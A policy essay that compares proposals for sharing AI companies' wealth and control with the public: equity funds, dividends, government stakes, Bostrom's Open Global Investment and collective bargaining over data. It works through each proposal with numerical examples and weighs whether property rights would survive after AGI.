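Sam Altman has suggested that every leading American AI developer give 5 per cent of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's stake at $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out a twentieth of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year from OpenAI's stake.

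A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make the largest AI companies hand over half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, according to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could try to block harmful decisions. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* says the bill has virtually no chance of passing.

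The bill's dividend could gradually weaken the control the bill provides. TAG24 notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money in June 2026, so their shares could hardly have funded a dividend. If the fund raised the money by selling 5 per cent of its shares each year, a 50 per cent stake would shrink to about 30 per cent in ten years.

Half of the stock might not carry half of the votes either. At Anthropic, a fund with half of the Class A shares would have about a quarter of the votes, and the founders would still outvote everyone else through their Class F share. The law would have to change the company's voting rules as well as its ownership.

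Alaskans can vote against a governor who cuts their dividend, but they have no legally enforceable right to the money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the funding for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget, like other spending. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to restore full dividends. But the state also needed the money for schools and other services, and the 2025 dividend was only $1,000.

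A public stake also gives the government a reason to favour the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of its models. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar objection in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. He thinks the government could not stay neutral if it owned part of the AI companies it buys from, taxes and investigates.

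Two of the US government's stakes in companies show how far income and control can be separated. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had used this veto power to keep the company from ending production at a mill in Illinois. The golden share would add almost nothing to a wealth fund, but it gave the government more say over that mill than a tenth of the profits would have.

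Scott Stanford objects in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that the main proposals all leave the equity with the government. Elon Musk has promised to give shares directly to children instead. The Standard's *Musk says every child in the US will get two SpaceX shares* (2026) values the gift at about $18 billion, or $255 for each child. Even if the children could vote all the shares together, Musk would still control most of the votes. They would also hold less than the 3 per cent of stock that SpaceX requires for suing, if the company were worth anything near the $1.5 trillion expected before it went public.

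### A large dividend or a binding vote

Suppose two countries each have a million adults and a fund that owns the main AI company. Ana's country pays her $20,000 a year, and the fund's managers decide everything. Ben's country pays him $2,000 a year, but its adults vote on how the fund uses its shares and who receives a dividend, and the managers must follow the result.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
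| Dividend | $20,000 a year | $2,000 a year |
| Decisions | None | One vote among a million |
| Who can stop the dividend | The managers | A majority of adults |
| Loss in the first year if it stops | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Ana's position is much better if only money matters. Ben would collect $40,000 over 20 years. Ana could expect to collect more than that unless, each year, the chance of permanently losing her dividend was above about one in three.

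Suppose the managers threaten to stop paying anyone who campaigns for tighter rules on the AI company. If the right to campaign is worth $3,000 to Ana, she will give it up to keep $20,000. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned of this kind of threat in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), saying that AI under government ownership could "condition the benefits of the many systems it controls on approved behavior". His warning applies equally to a private company that pays a dividend.

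Ben's managers would have to win a vote first. If 600,000 adults wanted to keep the right to campaign, the proposal would fail. Ben's vote would almost certainly not decide the result, so he has power mainly as part of a majority.

Ben would have much less protection if he were in a minority. If only 100,000 people wanted to campaign, the other 900,000 could exclude them and split their dividends, gaining about $222 each. He would need a rule that the majority could not easily change, such as a constitutional right to equal payments.

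### How money can reduce dependence

The example understates Ana's independence if she can save. With $40,000 in the bank, she could refuse the managers' demand and keep spending as before for two years while she looked for other income. The managers can stop future payments, but they would need a court or a compliant bank to take back what she has saved. A single large grant may therefore make someone more independent than the same amount paid in yearly instalments.

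Money gives people alternatives in ordinary life too. A worker with six months' savings can leave a bad employer before finding another job, and a union with a strike fund can strike for longer. Buller and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of cash payments to poor households in low- and middle-income countries. Of the 14 quantitative studies, 11 found evidence that the payments reduced violence by partners. The money may have made it easier for some women to leave, or to threaten to leave, though it may also have reduced stress at home.

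Money reduces dependence only if someone sells an alternative. If every hospital used the same AI system, a patient with $20,000 would depend on it as much as a patient with $2,000. People could, however, pool their money to build a rival. Sanders's dividend would total about $350 billion a year nationwide, nearly half of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. Even a tenth of the dividend could pay for a serious competitor, if people could agree to give up the money and those who control the existing system did not stop them.

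### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world should buy shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do roughly any intellectual work. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or tax them punitively. Countries that might otherwise start rival projects would have a share of the profits and some influence.

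People's influence would depend on the type of share they held. Bostrom gives an example of three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company had 900 million shares of the first class, 90 million of the second and 10 million of the third, holders of the third class would own 1 per cent of the company and have about 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only an illustration and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. He also suggests that founders could receive the third class.

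Bostrom defends the plan by comparing it with an American government project. He estimates that share ownership around the world has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A project that gave every American an equal stake and everyone else nothing would be more unequal, at about 0.96. He also doubts that such a project would stay democratic. Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, until he became president.

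The comparison works better for income than for decisions. Bostrom notes that the richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth, so with one vote per share they could probably outvote nearly everyone else combined. He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. Any of their governments or charities that had the money could buy shares for them.

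Foreign investors would also have to trust the host government in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A rival power would know that the United States could do the same to its shares in an American AI company.

Bostrom proposes putting some of the company's data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its promises. He also imagines a lock that would let a group of countries switch off important AI hardware if enough of them agreed. Both safeguards would give those countries direct control over something the company needs, which would probably deter the United States more than the shares would.

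### Bargaining over data

Writers, scientists and ordinary users produce information that AI developers want. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that these people form groups to negotiate over the use of that information. Because anyone can copy information cheaply, competition pushes its price towards zero, and a seller acting alone gets very little.

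Suppose an AI developer would lose $100 million a year without fresh local news from 1,000 newspapers. The newspapers' coverage overlaps, so losing any one would cost the developer only $20,000. The newspapers could get at most $20 million in total by negotiating separately, but they could ask for up to $100 million if they all refused together to supply their news. They would then be the kind of coalition described in Emerson's theory, formed by people who supply data instead of labour.

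They could also ask for more than money. Vincent and colleagues want negotiations to cover limits on how developers use the resulting models, and duties to report on that use. Hollywood's writers won similar terms in 2023 after striking for nearly five months. Their contract bars studios from requiring them to use AI. However, the writers were withholding their labour as well as their scripts.

A developer can keep using what its models have already learned, so a group can withhold only material the developer has not yet copied. Newspapers outside the group could also sell similar stories, and Meta's block on news in Canada shows that a platform may do without it. In the United States, a joint refusal to sell might break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to say clearly what they will allow.

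| Proposal | Income | What people could decide | If the payer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 5 per cent, from OpenAI alone | About $6 a year each | Only which politicians run the government | Vote for other politicians |
| Sanders's fund | More than $1,000 a year each | Which politicians choose the commission | Vote for other politicians |
| SpaceX gift | Shares worth $255 per child | Very little while Musk has most of the votes | Sell the shares when allowed |
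| Open Global Investment | Depends on the shares bought | Company votes, according to shares held | Sue, sell or rely on a government with data centres |
| Bargaining over data | Whatever the group negotiates | How AI developers may use the data | Withhold new data |

### Spreading control directly

Some measures reduce what a controller can demand without paying anyone. In the worked example of dependence, a client with a poor alternative would lose $80 if its supplier cut it off. The table varies the value of that alternative and the cost of switching to it.

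| Change | Value of the alternative | Switching cost | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $20 | $80 |
| Portability | $40 | $5 | $65 |
| A good rival supplier | $85 | $20 | $35 |
| Both | $85 | $5 | $20 |

Portability lets customers take their data and settings to another supplier, but that alone does little if the other supplier is much worse. Open-weight models can provide a better alternative, although criminals can use them too. Vincent and colleagues point out that open-weight models protect people less if the best closed models stay well ahead, or if only rich firms can afford to run the open ones.

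Public computing capacity would let universities and small firms run such models without relying on a commercial rival. But that capacity may still depend on the AI companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) reports that three companies are putting more than $1 billion into an American research programme, and that the government is expected to add $100 million. The National Compute platform is meant to combine 2 gigawatts of computing power by 2030, partly from commercial cloud providers. Researchers would get more computing power, but the companies could later reduce their support.

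National Compute is also launching a system that tests AI models before government agencies use them. Each agency will have its own secret criteria, so developers cannot train their models to pass. But the AI companies will still decide whether to release the models. Outside auditors can discover hidden steering or a dangerous flaw, and their findings help customers choose and journalists ask questions. But the auditors have control only if a law or contract makes the company act on those findings.

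### Whether property would keep its value

If human labour lost its value, people would have to live on their own property or on payments from property owners. Rudolf Laine argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that money would then buy results more easily. Today a rich person who wants excellent work has to find talented people and persuade them to help, and they may refuse. With AI, the rich person could buy the same work directly.

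Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel make a related argument about inequality in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Today, a factory owner who buys more machines also needs workers to run them, so each extra machine eventually adds less output. Robots that replaced the workers would remove this limit, and people who already had wealth could keep investing it and move further ahead.

Suppose two neighbours each earn $50,000, and one also has $100,000 in shares. If AI ended both their jobs and made the shares worth ten times as much, the shareholder could sell 5 per cent of them a year and start with the same income as before, while the other neighbour would have nothing. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* gives this as a reason to spread ownership, because most of the new wealth would go to those who "own the robots".

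The opposing view is that a share is only a claim that courts and police enforce. If the people who control the state's AI no longer need investors or workers, they may stop enforcing it. Khodorkovsky lost Yukos even though Russia still needed people to run its oil industry. Bostrom thinks AI companies could be especially tempting targets, because they might make enormous profits, employ few people and get the blame for lost jobs.

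Defenders of capital can reply that taking one person's property frightens everyone else who owns something, including generals, judges and politicians. This is why Bostrom wants many powerful people to hold shares. Owners can also keep their property after they stop being economically important. Britain's landed families kept their estates long after industry had overtaken farming, although inheritance taxes later helped force many to sell.

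Those who doubt that property will be safe can answer that such fears restrain a ruler only while the owners can do some harm. China's Communist government took landlords' fields in the early 1950s because it commanded the army and did not need the landlords. A future government could also protect its generals' shares and cancel everyone else's, since small shareholders would be easy to ignore.

Trammell and Patel favour steep taxes on capital, coordinated between countries. This assumes that governments will stay strong enough to tax the owners and that voters will still be able to make them do it. If voters lost that power, a government could keep the money.

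Laine's case is convincing as long as courts protect owners from whoever controls the AI. During that time, a small investor would be much safer than someone with only a wage. If courts stopped protecting owners, large owners might still be able to bargain with the government, especially if they ran data centres or factories that it needed. Small investors would have to rely on their votes, and on soldiers and officials who were still willing to accept election results.
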